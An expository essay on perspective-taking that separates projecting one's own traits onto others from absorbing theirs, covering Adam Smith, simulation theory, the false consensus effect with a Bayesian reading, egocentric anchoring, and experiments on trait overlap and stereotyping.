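# Self-projection and absorption of the other in perspective-taking

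## Two ways in which imagining another person can make self and other overlap

Perspective-taking is the deliberate imagining of a situation from another person's point of view. A chess player does it when she asks what she would move from the other side of the board, and a nurse does it when he tries to see the ward as a frightened patient sees it. Psychologists call the person being imagined the target. They study perspective-taking in large part for its social effects, such as more helping and less stereotyping. People who have just imagined being someone also tend to describe themselves and that person in more similar terms. Self-other overlap is the degree to which the two descriptions agree.

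Imagining another person can make self and other overlap through projection or absorption. In projection, the imaginer attributes his own traits, preferences or feelings to the target. This changes his view of the target but not of himself, so a manager who projects onto an employee may misjudge the employee. In absorption, the imaginer's self-concept, meaning what he believes about his own traits, preferences and past, shifts toward the target's traits. A manager who absorbs an employee's traits comes away with a changed opinion of himself.

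### A checklist of four traits

Suppose a man receives a list of four adjectives (tidy, shy, bold, funny). He ticks tidy, shy and funny for himself, and bold and funny for a colleague. He then spends ten minutes imagining the colleague's day and ticks the adjectives for both of them again. The table shows two possible results.

| | Ticks for himself | Ticks for the colleague | Shared ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
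| Before imagining | tidy, shy, funny | bold, funny | 1 |
| After, with projection | tidy, shy, funny | bold, funny, shy | 2 |
| After, with absorption | tidy, shy, funny, bold | bold, funny | 2 |

(A person can be shy at parties and bold in negotiations, so nothing stops him from ticking both.)

Overlap rises from one to two in either case, so a researcher who has only that score cannot tell which list changed. Dividing the shared ticks by the number of ticks the man gave himself does not solve the problem. Projection then yields two thirds and absorption one half, but a man who ticked all four traits for himself from the start and shares two of them with his colleague also scores one half, without having absorbed anything. Some overlap involves no change to either list. Both men may be funny, or the man may have ticked "funny" for both of them because he believes that nearly everyone in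 his office is.

Three ratings settle the matter: a self-rating before the imagining, a rating of the target, and a self-rating afterwards. Take boldness on a scale from 1 to 7. The man rates himself 2, the colleague 6, and himself again 3. Write these as S₀, T and S₁. Absorption is then the drop in distance between self and target,

|S₀ − T| − |S₁ − T|,

which here is 4 − 3 = 1. T is the same number in both terms, so only the self can have moved. For projection the researcher compares T with S₀, because the man gave S₀ before he imagined anything and the exercise cannot have altered it. If people who imagine the colleague's day rate him 4, while similar people who only read about it rate him 6, then imagining has pulled the target toward the earlier self-rating of 2.

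Both calculations need a comparison group. In the case of projection, the target is rated only once, so there is no earlier rating to compare it with. Absorption is measured by having people rate themselves twice, but they rarely give exactly the same answer both times, and low scores tend to drift back toward the middle of the scale. For a man who began at 2, that drift would move his rating toward his colleague's. Experiments have tended to test for projection or absorption, not both. Davis and colleagues (1996) looked for people's own traits in their descriptions of the person they had imagined, while Meyer, Zhao and Tamir (2019) took self-ratings before and after and looked for movement toward that person.

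Overlap is also less of a single thing than the checklist suggests. In *Self-other overlap and its relationship to perspective taking*, Myers (2009) had participants complete several established overlap measures for their best friend and for an acquaintance. The answers fell into two factors, perceived closeness (how near one feels to the person) and attribute overlap (how many traits one shares with them). Myers then had participants take a stranger's perspective, which affected the two factors differently. In a third study, which examined the direction of overlap, perceived closeness predicted how far people's beliefs changed toward the target's, even after controlling for empathy and liking. This is a hint of absorption, though in beliefs and attitudes rather than in traits. The difference between the two factors is also a reason to be careful with any study that reports "more overlap"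 without saying which measure it used.

### Imagining oneself and imagining the other

Experimenters usually prompt perspective-taking with a sentence or two of instruction. They ask participants to imagine either how they themselves would feel in the target's situation or how the target feels. The social psychologist Ezra Stotland compared these two standard instructions in work published in 1969, and Batson, Early and Salvarani (1997) tested whether they lead to different emotions. Undergraduates in the 1997 study heard what they believed was a pilot radio interview with a young woman in serious need. The researchers told a third of them to remain objective, a third to imagine how the woman felt, and a third to imagine how they would feel in her situation.

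Imagining the woman's feelings produced empathy, while imagining one's own feelings in her place produced both empathy and personal distress. The difference mattered to the experimenters because earlier research had tied empathy to altruistic motives and distress to egoistic ones. In *These Things Called Empathy*, Batson later listed the two exercises separately among eight phenomena that people call empathy.

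The radio experiment's results concern emotions, and a listener can be upset by a stranger's story without changing his mind about her character or his own. The results therefore don't justify pairing "imagine how you would feel" with projection and "imagine how he feels" with absorption.

There are also reasons to expect the pairing to fail. Waytz and Mitchell (2011), in *Two mechanisms for simulating other minds*, distinguish self-projection from mirroring, in which an observer undergoes the same momentary state as the person observed (a wince at someone else's injury, say). In self-projection, one imagines oneself in the other's situation, predicts one's own thoughts and feelings there, and assumes that the other would think and feel the same. Participants told to "imagine how you would feel" need to take only the first two steps. Projection in the checklist's sense occurs at the third,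 which a participant can decline to take ("I would panic, but she sounds like the calm type"). The same instruction could also lead to absorption. A student who pictures himself coping with the woman's troubles may decide that he is tougher than he had thought, and if she is tough, his self-rating has moved toward hers.

The instruction "Imagine how he feels" does not reliably produce absorption either, because it sets what participants imagine but not where they get the content. Its effect depends on what they know. Participants who hear a short interview with a woman learn a lot about her troubles but almost nothing about whether she is tidy. If they are asked to rate her tidiness, they may draw on their own habits, which is projection even though the instruction directed them away from themselves, or on their beliefs about young women in general, which is stereotyping.

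### Adam Smith's two descriptions of sympathy

The contrast is much older than the experiments. Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) begins from the premise that nobody directly experiences what another person feels. Smith argues that even when our brother is on the rack, we cannot sense his pain. We can form an idea of it only by imagining "what we ourselves should feel in the like situation", and on Smith's account the imagination can copy only the impressions of our own senses.

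This is very nearly the instruction "imagine how you would feel". Smith acknowledges that people pity a man who has lost his reason, even though the man himself may be laughing and singing. They pity him because they consider what they would feel in his condition if they could, impossibly, still judge it with their present understanding. They also pity the dead for the cold and loneliness of the grave, by placing "our own living souls in their inanimated bodies". Both are extreme cases of projection, since the target has none of the feelings the observer imagines.

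Late in the book he gives a different description, while arguing against philosophers who derive all moral sentiment from self-love. Those philosophers would have a case if sympathy meant only asking how one would feel oneself. His example is condoling with a man who has lost his only son. He writes that the sympathiser asks what he would suffer if he really were the bereaved father, rather than what he would suffer, with his own character and profession, if he had a son who died: "I not only change circumstances with you, but I change persons and characters." A man can likewise sympathise with a woman in childbirth, though he cannot conceive of suffering her pains in his own person.

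It is debatable how far the two descriptions conflict. In the opening chapter, a few lines after the remark about one's own feelings, Smith writes that observers "become in some measure the same person with" the sufferer, so he may have been describing a single act in two ways. But if the imagination can copy only one's own impressions, it is hard to see how the sympathiser could take on the father's character, as Smith's reply to the self-love theorists requires.

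Changing persons with someone also does not by itself amount to absorption, which requires people to see themselves differently after they stop imagining. Smith calls the change imaginary, and in neither passage does he claim that the sympathiser keeps any of the father's character afterwards. If someone changed persons completely but then saw themselves just as before, the three ratings would show no absorption.

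### Goldman's projection and Gordon's transformation

Philosophers of mind reopened the matter in the 1980s, when they disputed how people work out what others think. Some held that people apply a tacit psychological theory, while simulation theorists held that people use their own minds as a stand-in for the other person's. On the simulation view, a chess player predicts an opponent's move by feeding the opponent's beliefs and goals into her own decision-making and seeing which move results. Alvin Goldman and Robert Gordon both defended simulation but disagreed about what it consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) sets out both positions, though it is not a neutral account because Gordon co-wrote the 2017 revision.

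Goldman's version has three stages. Suppose Lisa sees John's disgusted face. She first comes to have a simulated disgust of her own, then introspects and classifies the state as disgust, and finally judges that John is disgusted. Projection is built into the last stage, because Lisa assigns to John a state she found in herself. The procedure gives good answers when the simulator has first replaced her own beliefs and wishes with the target's. Any that she fails to replace carry over into her judgment, and she takes the target to be more like her than he is.

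Gordon thinks this picture leaves out an option. Someone who wants to know the mind of a certain Mr Tees can simulate himself in Mr Tees's situation, but he can also simulate Mr Tees in that situation. "I" in his imagination then refers to Mr Tees. Gordon describes this as "transforming myself in imagination into Mr Tees", much as actors become their characters. Once the transformation is complete, the simulator has nothing left to transfer to Mr Tees, because the simulation already represents him. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also counts adopting different character traits as a form of role-taking, alongside changes of place, time or social role.

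The standard objection is that having a simulated feeling differs from judging that somebody else has it, and that only the judgement amounts to knowing that person's mind. Gordon answers that most understanding of others needs no such judgement. Goldman also insists that a simulator must be able to recognise her own mental states by introspection. John Michael, in *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection*, defends Gordon on this point with Wittgenstein's idea that people who say what they feel are often expressing the feeling, not reporting on an inner inspection. This dispute matters less for the trait experiments, because a rating scale requires an explicit judgement about the target, however the participant reaches it. Even a participant who had transformed himself perfectly into Mr Tees would have to step back to rate him.

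Gordon's later work makes the opposition less sharp. *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World* (2021) distinguishes projection onto a person, which imposes one's own outlook on them, from projection into a person, which is a shift to theirs. On this account, simulation starts with the first and moves toward the second through a series of corrections. An observer who sees a walker approach a puddle expects him to go round it, because she would. If he walks straight into it while looking at his phone, she removes the puddle from the facts she takes him to be acting on. Gordon rejects starting from a blank slate, because that throws away a good opening guess, and refusing ever to revise, because that can never accommodate a difference between people.

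Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, goes further and denies that the opening guess is a transfer. He proposes that the brain by default uses the same coding for self and other, which he calls agent-neutral. It treats the puddle as there for everyone until some surprise forces a distinction between what one person knows and what another does. This adds a third source of overlap, in which the descriptions of self and other match because the brain has not yet distinguished them. Gordon's main argument is economy, because he holds that a brain that shares its coding has less to store and compute. His examples are facts, desires and emotions. Whether the proposal extends to beliefs about being shy or tidy is an open question, but it is a reason not to assume that every agreement between self and target arose because one description moved toward the other.

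A language model trained to predict the writing of many authors also has to produce the words of people other than itself, if it has a self. Does it attribute its own traits to those authors, does it take on theirs, or does neither description fit?

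## The false consensus effect: predicting other people from one's own answers

The longest-studied form of projection in people is in their guesses about groups. Katz and Allport noticed in 1931 that students who admitted to more cheating expected more cheating from others. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave the pattern its modern name and tested it on topics including speeding fines and brown bread.

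The false consensus effect is the tendency of people who make a choice to think it more common than people who reject it do. It is a difference between the two groups' estimates, not between either estimate and the truth. A man who would walk a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few others would, but he probably thinks such people are less rare than his spectators do. Textbooks often define the effect more loosely. FORRT's chapter *False Consensus Effect* defines it as overestimating how far others share one's beliefs, preferences and behaviours. That is a stronger claim, and some of the original data contradict it.

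### Sandwich boards at Stanford

In the best-known of the four studies, 80 Stanford undergraduates arrived for an experiment on "communication techniques". The experimenter asked them to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board and tally how people responded. For half the students the board read "Eat at Joe's", and for the other half "Repent". Anyone who refused would still get course credit. The students privately ticked yes or no and then estimated what percentage of their peers would agree to wear the board.

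| Sign | Actually agreed | Estimate by those who agreed | Estimate by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at Joe's | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% |
| Repent | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% |
| Both signs | 60% | 62.2% | 33.0% |

Students who refused to wear the "Repent" sign thought that fewer than one in four would wear it, when half had agreed. But the students who agreed to wear "Eat at Joe's" underestimated how large a majority they were in. Another 104 students only read about the request and said what they would do. The gap between the estimates of those who would agree and those who would refuse was nearly the same (61.4% against 30.4%), so the effect does not depend on whether the choice is real.

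In a separate questionnaire, 320 students each read one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a supermarket wants to use the reader's unscripted praise in a television advertisement. Students who would sign the release thought 75.6% of their peers would sign, and those who would not thought 57.3% would. In another, a professor lets the class vote on whether to write term papers alone or in teams of three. Here 80% of the students preferred to write alone. They guessed that 67.4% of their peers would share that preference, while the rest guessed that 45.9% would prefer to write alone. Both groups underestimated the majority, but the false consensus effect still appeared because the students who preferred to write alone gave the higher estimate.

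The remaining study asked 80 students to describe themselves on a list of habits, traits and expectations and then to estimate how many college students fitted each description. The estimates differed in the predicted direction on 32 of 34 usable items, but the size of the difference varied widely. Supporters of women's liberation estimated that 57.3% of students supported it, while non-supporters estimated 33.4%. People who preferred brown bread estimated that 52.5% of students did too, while those who preferred white bread estimated 37.4%. Men and women gave nearly the same estimate of the percentage of students who were men (58.7% and 57.1%).

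Ross and colleagues also asked students, after they had made their own decisions about the sandwich board, to rate the traits of two earlier participants, one who had supposedly agreed and one who had refused. Students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about the person who agreed than about the one who refused, while students who had agreed drew roughly equal conclusions about both. Ross and colleagues proposed that people treat behaviour as evidence of personality when it seems unusual, and that choices that differ from their own seem more unusual to them. If that is right, projection also shapes what people believe about those who turn out to be different from them.

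A correlation between people's choices and their estimates does not by itself establish projection, because students might first guess what most people would do and then go along with it. In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) told students that twenty out of twenty participants in the Stanford study had agreed to wear the board. Of the students who made their own hypothetical choice after hearing this, 43% said they would agree, compared with 31% of those who had chosen beforehand. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it is in the direction that conformity would predict, so I would not rule out that conformity plays a part.

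The two groups may also be picturing different situations. A student who imagines jeering friends will refuse the board and expect others to refuse, while one who imagines amused strangers will accept and expect others to accept. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* tested this by giving people either a general or a specific version of the same question. The general version, which left more room for interpretation, produced a larger effect. Some of the gap therefore comes from what people picture when they read a question rather than from a belief that others share their tastes.

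### One's own answer is a sample of one

The 1977 paper treats the effect as a bias. As Krueger and Clement reconstruct its reasoning, one person's response is almost no evidence about a population, and if endorsers and non-endorsers give different estimates, some of them must be wrong. The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that a wrong estimate can still come from sound reasoning. If two people each draw one chip from the same urn, and one draws blue and the other red, they should give different estimates of how many chips are blue. At least one estimate will be wrong, but each person has made sensible use of the only chip they have seen.

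A person's own answer is like that chip. If many people in a population would say yes, a randomly chosen member is likely to say yes. Correlation is symmetric, so a member who says yes has some evidence that many others would too. Dawes (1999) complained that even some psychology professors don't understand that one can infer a base rate from a single observation.

The size of the inference depends on what one believed beforehand. Call the share of the population that would say yes θ, and suppose that every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first (a uniform prior). The chance that a random member says yes is θ, so after one's own yes, the credibility of each value becomes proportional to θ. The density is 2θ, and the best estimate of the share is its mean:

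∫₀¹ θ · 2θ dθ = 2/3.

For someone who said no, the density is 2(1 − θ) and the mean is 1/3. More generally, if k of n answers, including one's own, are yes, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

Now suppose both people see the answers of 100 others, of whom 60 said yes. The person who said yes has 61 yeses out of 101 and should estimate 62/103, or 60.2%. The person who said no has 60 out of 101 and should estimate 61/103, or 59.2%. The justified gap has shrunk from 33 percentage points to one. With m other answers, the gap is 1/(m + 3).

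The sandwich-board estimates, 62.2% and 33.0%, are very close to 2/3 and 1/3. By this standard, the students in the most famous demonstration of false consensus were, if anything, slightly too cautious about generalising from themselves.

I don't think this settles the matter, because the students had spent months or years around other Stanford students and knew something about how easily embarrassed they were. If that experience was as informative as ten evenly split answers, the right estimates would be 7/13 and 6/13, a gap of about 8 points, and the observed gap of 29 would be far too large. The average gap across the four stories, 17 points, would be right for someone whose experience was as informative as about three other people's answers. The gap in estimates of how many students are men would be right for someone who had seen about sixty. It makes sense that this number is higher,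 since students can see who is a man and have rarely seen anyone asked to appear in a supermarket advertisement. But nobody measured what the students already knew, so we can't tell from the percentages alone whether they projected too much.

The accuracy of projection also depends on how lopsided opinion is. In a population that splits 60 to 40, people who guess that 2/3 of others share their answer are off by an average of 14.7 points, while a guess of 50% is off by only 10. In a population that splits 90 to 10, projection is off by an average of 26.7 points and a guess of 50% is off by 40. Projection helps because most people are in the majority on most questions, and it helps more when majorities are large.

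Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, tested whether people would predict others more accurately if they projected less. Participants predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average graduate-school peer, or their own spouse. Hoch then calculated how much weight each participant should have given to their own attitudes, given what else they seemed to know about the target. Overall, 65% would have been more accurate if they had relied on their own attitudes even more.

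Whether people projected too much depended heavily on the target. Of those predicting consumers, 63% did, compared with 16% of those predicting peers and 24% of those predicting spouses. Some people overestimated agreement but would still have benefited from projecting more, because they had trouble identifying other useful information about the target and using it consistently.

### Overweighting one's own answer

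Krueger and Clement accept that some projection is rational and test whether people project more than they should. For each person, they compare answers to many statements with the errors in that person's estimates of how many people endorse each one, where an error is the estimate minus the actual figure. If people project by the right amount, their estimates will be higher for statements they endorse, but only by as much as actual endorsement is higher for those statements, so their errors will be unrelated to their own answers. If the errors are higher for statements they endorse, they are projecting too much. Krueger and Clement call the correlation between endorsements and errors the truly false consensus effect.

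In their worked example, a filmgoer likes actors A, B and C but not D, and might make either of two sets of guesses.

| Actor | Likes the actor? | Actual share of fans | Bold guess (error) | Cautious guess (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 70% | 80% (+10) | 60% (−10) |
| B | Yes | 70% | 80% (+10) | 60% (−10) |
| C | Yes | 30% | 80% (+50) | 60% (+30) |
| D | No | 30% | 20% (−10) | 40% (+10) |

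Both sets of the filmgoer's guesses follow his own tastes perfectly, and both correlate equally well with the true figures (0.58). But the correlation between his tastes and his errors is 0.66 for the bold guesses and −0.17 for the cautious ones, so he overprojects in the bold column and slightly underprojects in the cautious one.

In their first experiment, 122 Brown University undergraduates agreed or disagreed with 40 statements from a personality inventory ("I like poetry", "I have no fear of spiders") and later estimated how many people in general would agree. For all 40 statements, students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who disagreed. The correlation between endorsements and errors averaged 0.16, modest but reliably above zero. The researchers warned some students about the bias and asked them to avoid it, showed others the true percentage after each guess, and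 did both for a third group. None of this reduced the correlation, although the feedback made estimates somewhat more accurate.

The same experiment contains good evidence for Hoch's side. The students' estimates correlated only weakly with the true percentages (0.07), and the correlation fell to 0.01 when the researchers controlled for the students' own answers. The little that students got right about which statements were popular therefore came from projecting. Typical and atypical students projected equally, so the least typical students made the worst errors.

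This first test has a weakness because the true percentages came from a national sample of adults, while the participants were undergraduates at a selective university. For one statement, "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", national agreement was 47%, but in a later experiment 61% of the students agreed. A student who judged his fellow students perfectly and assumed that other adults were much the same would appear to overproject. Hoch's participants also projected too much onto consumers but rarely did so with peers. Such overprojection could come from misjudging how representative one's own circle is, rather than from a special attachment to one's own answer.

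The second experiment avoids most of that problem. Ninety-seven students judged only the statement about criticism and saw one other person's answer. They believed a computer had picked this person at random from earlier participants, but the researchers had made up the answer. When a student and the stranger disagreed, the student had one yes and one no to go on, so which answer was the student's own should make no difference to the estimate. The final estimates of how many people would agree with the statement were as follows.

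| | Other person agreed | Other person disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Student agreed | 71.1% | 58.9% |
| Student disagreed | 47.2% | 40.4% |

Where the two answers conflicted, students who agreed with the statement still gave an estimate almost 12 points higher than students who disagreed. Across the whole table, the students' own answer moved the estimate by 21 points, and the other person's answer moved it by less than 10. The students also expected the other person to project about as much as they themselves did. They evidently understood the bias well enough to predict it in a stranger, but did not correct for it in their own estimates.

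In a third experiment, 222 students read about the Stanford sandwich-board study and estimated how many participants had agreed to wear the board. They then imagined meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, then twenty, and gave a new estimate each time. At the start, students who would have worn the board gave estimates 19.8 points higher than those who would not. After twenty imagined meetings, the gap was still 14.9 points, when by the 1/(m + 3) formula it should have been about 4. Twenty people narrowed the gap only as much as fewer than two should have.

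Students may have sensibly discounted twenty out of twenty as a suspicious result, but results from a second group of 97 students suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. These students estimated the share of blue chips in an urn after drawing one, three and twenty chips, all blue, and were clearly told that any mix was equally likely. Their estimates also moved less than they should have, reaching about 84% after twenty chips when the formula gives 95%. People are generally slow to learn from samples, even when they have no reason to distrust a stranger.

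The urn task is also what I find the most convincing argument against reading false consensus as intuitive statistics. Dawes argues that people treat their own answer as a sample of one. Yet three quarters of the students in the urn task kept their estimate at 50% after drawing a single blue chip. People who ignore one chip but shift their estimate by 20 points for one answer of their own are not applying the same rule to both. Their estimates may be nearly right when they know nothing else, but the third experiment suggests that they keep using the same process when they get better evidence.

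### Projection onto in-groups and out-groups

If a person's own answer is a draw from a population, it is better evidence about that population than about others. A nurse's opinion of night shifts is decent evidence of what other nurses think but poor evidence of what accountants think. A person who reasons statistically should therefore project more onto groups they belong to (in-groups) than onto groups they don't (out-groups). They should still project somewhat onto out-groups, since nurses and accountants have plenty in common.

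In a meta-analysis, *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups*, Robbins and Krueger (2005) found that people project more strongly onto in-groups than onto out-groups. Riketta (2008) describes the usual result more starkly, as projection onto in-groups and no significant projection onto out-groups. Using the error-based test, Krueger and Zeiger (1993) found overprojection when people judged the general population or their own gender, but not when they judged the other gender.

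This counts somewhat against the idea that projection is blind, because people who assumed everyone was like them would project regardless of group. The statistical account fits better, but it has trouble explaining why projection would stop completely at the group boundary, since men and women answer many questions similarly. A process that ran automatically only for "people like me" would also produce the pattern. In Ames's (2004) account, similarity determines whether people project or stereotype.

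The in-group results, more than the sandwich-board results, may reflect absorption as well as projection. Many of the in-group studies correlate people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of their group, which measures overlap but not what caused it. A new nurse may think that nurses are patient because she is, but she may also have come to see herself as patient because nurses are supposed to be. The second process is absorption, with a group as the target. Comparing in-groups with out-groups does not separate absorption from projection, since people have more reason to take on the traits of a group they belong to.

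### Starting from oneself and adjusting

The most developed account of how people make these estimates is anchoring and adjustment, in which they start from their own view and correct it step by step, usually too little. Van Boven describes a version for emotions, in which people first estimate how they themselves would react to a situation and then adjust for how the other person differs. Ames and Mason, in *Mind Perception*, give the example of judging how someone would feel when offered money to lip-synch in front of a large audience. An observer who underestimates his own stage fright will start with too low an estimate of the performer's.

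Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, propose that people guess another person's view by starting from their own and adjusting until they reach an answer that seems plausible. Suppose two office workers read the same email from their manager, "Great job on the budget." Anna believes the manager was furious about the budget and rates the message 9 out of 10 for sarcasm. Ben believes the manager was delighted and rates it 1. Both have to guess how a newcomer would rate it, and both think anything from 3 to 6 is plausible. Anna works down from 9 and stops at 6. Ben works up from 1 and stops at 3. Their guesses differ because each stopped at the first plausible rating they reached.

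The account makes several predictions, and the experiments supported them. Judging that someone sees things differently should take longer than judging that they see things the same way, because it requires adjustment, and participants were slower to say that another person's perception would differ from their own. People in a hurry should stop adjusting sooner and give answers closer to their own view, and time pressure did increase egocentric bias, including in a task on how others would interpret ambiguous messages. People with a reason to be accurate should adjust further, and rewards for accuracy reduced the bias. Participants who were more inclined to accept the first plausible values they reached also showed more bias than those inclined to reject them.

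The result on rewards seems to conflict with Krueger and Clement's finding that warnings did not reduce projection. They thought projection was probably an automatic association, which instruction and effort do little to change. But someone who has stopped at the edge of the plausible range nearest his own view believes he has already allowed for that view, so a warning to allow for it may change nothing. A reward gives him a reason to keep adjusting. The tasks also differed, since one group of students estimated percentages of the whole population and the other guessed how people would perceive particular things. I take the two results as evidence that effort can reduce projection in some tasks, but not that it can remove it.

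Tamir and Mitchell (2013) looked at response times more closely. They asked participants for their own attitudes and those of another person, and measured the gap between the two on each item. When the other person was similar to them, participants took longer to judge that person's attitude as the gap grew, as expected if people start from their own answer and adjust it toward the other's. This pattern did not appear for dissimilar people. The finding agrees with the in-group results and suggests that people may not start from their own answer when the other person seems unlike them.

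Response times don't show whether the starting point is really the self. According to Ames and Mason, Krueger argued in 1998 that projection happens in perception, when people first take in whatever they are judging. On this view, someone who prefers brown bread finds it better and expects other people to notice, without consulting his own preference and attributing it to them. That is close to Gordon's proposal that the brain codes things the same way for everyone until a difference forces it to distinguish between people. Gordon's proposal, too, predicts that judging someone to be different takes longer, because making an exception takes extra work.

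Studying guilty pleasures might show whether people predict others' tastes from their own preferences or from how good something seems to them. Someone who loves a film he considers dreadful should expect others to love it in the first case and to dislike it in the second.

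## Davis and colleagues, 1996: giving one's own traits to the person imagined

The students who guessed how many others would wear a sandwich board or prefer brown bread did not have to imagine anyone in particular. Trying to see things as one specific person does might reduce projection, because it turns attention toward somebody else, or increase it, because people have only their own minds to imagine with.

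In the first experiment of *Effect of perspective taking on the cognitive representation of persons* (Davis, Conklin and colleagues, 1996), observers indicated which traits described themselves. Later they encountered a stranger, some with instructions to take the stranger's role, and indicated which traits described that person. Observers with role-taking instructions were more likely than the others to give the stranger traits they had earlier claimed for themselves.

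Galinsky and Moskowitz (2000) add in *Perspective-taking* that men imagined a man and women imagined a woman, and that the stranger did not belong to a stereotyped group. Overlap was the percentage of their own traits that observers also gave to the stranger. If a man ticked tidy, shy and funny for himself but only funny for the stranger, the overlap was one third. If he also ticked shy for the stranger, it was two thirds. Overlap rose both when observers imagined themselves in the stranger's place and when they imagined being the stranger. In the radio experiment, the two instructions produced different emotions, but here they had the same effect on trait overlap.

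Observers described themselves only before they took anyone's role, so Davis and colleagues had S₀ and T from the boldness example but no S₁. The increase in overlap must therefore come from how observers described the stranger, which is good evidence of projection. The experiment provides no evidence either way about absorption. If an observer had come away thinking himself bolder because the stranger was bold, the researchers would have had no record of it, and his overlap score would have been the same.

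### Favourable traits and a distracting task

The increase was largest for favourable traits. This may be because people come to like whomever they imagine. Suppose an observer ticks eight of ten favourable adjectives for herself. Imagining the stranger makes her like him more, so she ticks five more favourable adjectives for him without thinking of herself. On average, four of those five will match her own, so her overlap score rises even though she has not projected her traits onto him.

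Davis and colleagues found that role-taking made observers like the stranger more and feel more similar to him. According to Galinsky and Moskowitz, neither change accounted for the overlap. Elsewhere in the same paper they write, more cautiously, that most of the overlap effects remained "at least marginal" after adjustment for liking. Liking may therefore explain part of the increase in overlap. They also suspect some deliberate generosity, since observers rated the stranger immediately after taking his role and may have thought it unkind to give him their own faults.

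In the second experiment, some of the role-taking observers also did a distracting memory task. Among observers who did not have this task, role-taking again increased overlap, mainly on favourable traits. Davis and colleagues report that the memory task significantly reduced overlap on both favourable and unfavourable traits.

Galinsky and Moskowitz describe this result differently. They say distraction interfered with how freely observers gave the stranger traits in general, but not with how they gave the stranger their own traits. They conclude that role-taking activates the self-concept automatically. Both descriptions could be true if distraction made observers tick fewer traits of every kind. For example, an observer might give the stranger six of her own ten traits and four of ten others, but only four and two when distracted. Her overlap would drop from 60% to 40%, but she would still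 give the stranger two more of her own traits than of the others. Whether projection after role-taking seems to require effort therefore depends on whether one looks at the overlap or at this difference.

The fall in overlap is hard to explain by anchoring and adjustment. Epley and colleagues found that people in a hurry gave answers closer to their own view, but the distracted observers' answers were further from theirs. Perhaps the observers had too little attention left to follow the instructions. If so, the experiment shows that role-taking requires effort, but not whether projection requires effort once role-taking has begun.

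### From one old man to the elderly

If imagining a person brings one's own traits to mind, those traits might displace a stereotype. Galinsky and Moskowitz tested this with a photograph of an elderly man sitting near a newspaper stand. In their first experiment, 37 undergraduates spent about five minutes writing about a typical day in his life. A third received no further instructions, a third was told to avoid stereotypes, and a third was told to imagine the day as if they were the man, "looking at the world through his eyes". This wording is close to "imagine how you would feel", and Galinsky had found that it produced the distress associated with that instruction.

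Raters who did not know which instructions each student had received scored the essays for stereotyping from 1 to 9. The averages were 6.8 with no instruction, 5.4 for students who avoided stereotypes and 4.4 for those who imagined being the man. The students then had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were words. Those who had tried to avoid stereotypes recognised words such as "lonely" and "stubborn" in 451 milliseconds, compared with 510 for students with no instruction and 529 for those who had imagined being the man. Trying to avoid the stereotype had apparently kept it in students' minds, while imagining the man's day reduced stereotyping in the essays without that side effect.

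The second experiment measured overlap. The students rated themselves from 1 to 7 on 90 traits, wrote the same essay, and filled in unrelated questionnaires for about 15 minutes. Then they rated the elderly in general on the same 90 traits. The experimenters presented the essay and the ratings as separate studies and never mentioned which group the man belonged to. Five of the traits, such as "dull" and "dependent", measured stereotyping. For the other 85, the researchers calculated the distance between each student's ratings of himself and of the elderly, so a smaller number means more overlap. The results for 82 students were as follows.

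| Instructions for the essay | Distance between self and the elderly | Stereotypic traits given to the elderly |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine being the man | 1.66 | 3.99 |
| Avoid stereotypes | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| None | 1.91 | 4.53 |

The students had rated themselves before they saw the photograph, so again only their ratings of others could have changed. The projection spread from one man to his whole group, and the students projected unfavourable traits as well as favourable ones. Galinsky and Moskowitz take the projection of unfavourable traits as evidence that the students were not being deliberately generous.

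The movement was small, about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and the distance between a student's ratings of herself and of the elderly can shrink without projection. Suppose most students rate themselves 5 for energy and the elderly 3. A student who raises the elderly to 4 has halved the distance, whether she was thinking of her own energy or had come to think better of old people. Comparing her ratings of the elderly with a classmate's self-ratings would help distinguish these explanations. If her ratings moved just as close to the classmate's, she has not projected anything particular to herself. When the researchers adjusted for how favourable the essays were, the differences in overlap fell just short of significance, so a better opinion of old people may be part of the explanation.

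Galinsky and Moskowitz also tested whether overlap reduced stereotyping. Once they held overlap constant statistically, the three groups no longer differed reliably in how many stereotypic traits they gave the elderly. The researchers propose that the self-concept and the stereotype compete to organise an impression, and that the more recently activated one tends to win. Since the same students produced both sets of ratings in one sitting, the analysis cannot show which change came first. In a third experiment, the researchers created groups from a trivial distinction, so that no stereotypes were attached to them. Imagining a member of the other group still improved people's evaluations of that group. People could have extended their favourable self-image to the other group, since there was no stereotype for the self-concept to compete with.

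### Doctors as well as construction workers

Most stereotypes in this research were negative, so people might have stopped using them out of kindness. Wang, Ku and colleagues (2014), in *Stupid doctors and smart construction workers*, point out that earlier studies used only negative stereotypes, which made it impossible to separate kindness from a general reduction in stereotyping. They also included targets with positive stereotypes, and perspective-taking reduced stereotyping of both kinds.

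If perspective-taking worked through kindness, it should have left a flattering stereotype of doctors unchanged or even strengthened it, whereas projection would weaken it. A student who thinks of herself as fairly bright and somewhat disorganised, and who projects those traits onto a doctor, will see the doctor as less impressive than the stereotype. If she projects them onto a construction worker, she may see the worker as cleverer than the stereotype.

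Another explanation does not involve the self. Todd, Galinsky and Bodenhausen (2012), in *Perspective Taking Undermines Stereotype Maintenance Processes*, propose that imagining someone makes people pay more attention to facts that contradict a stereotype. In one experiment, 32 undergraduates saw a photograph of a young Black man called Robert and read thirty short descriptions of things he had done. Ten were hostile ("swore at the sales clerk"), which matched a stereotype of African Americans, ten were kind, and ten were neither. Students who read with detachment later remembered more of the hostile acts than the kind ones. Those who had imagined being Robert remembered both about equally, because they recalled more kind acts than the detached readers did and no fewer hostile ones.

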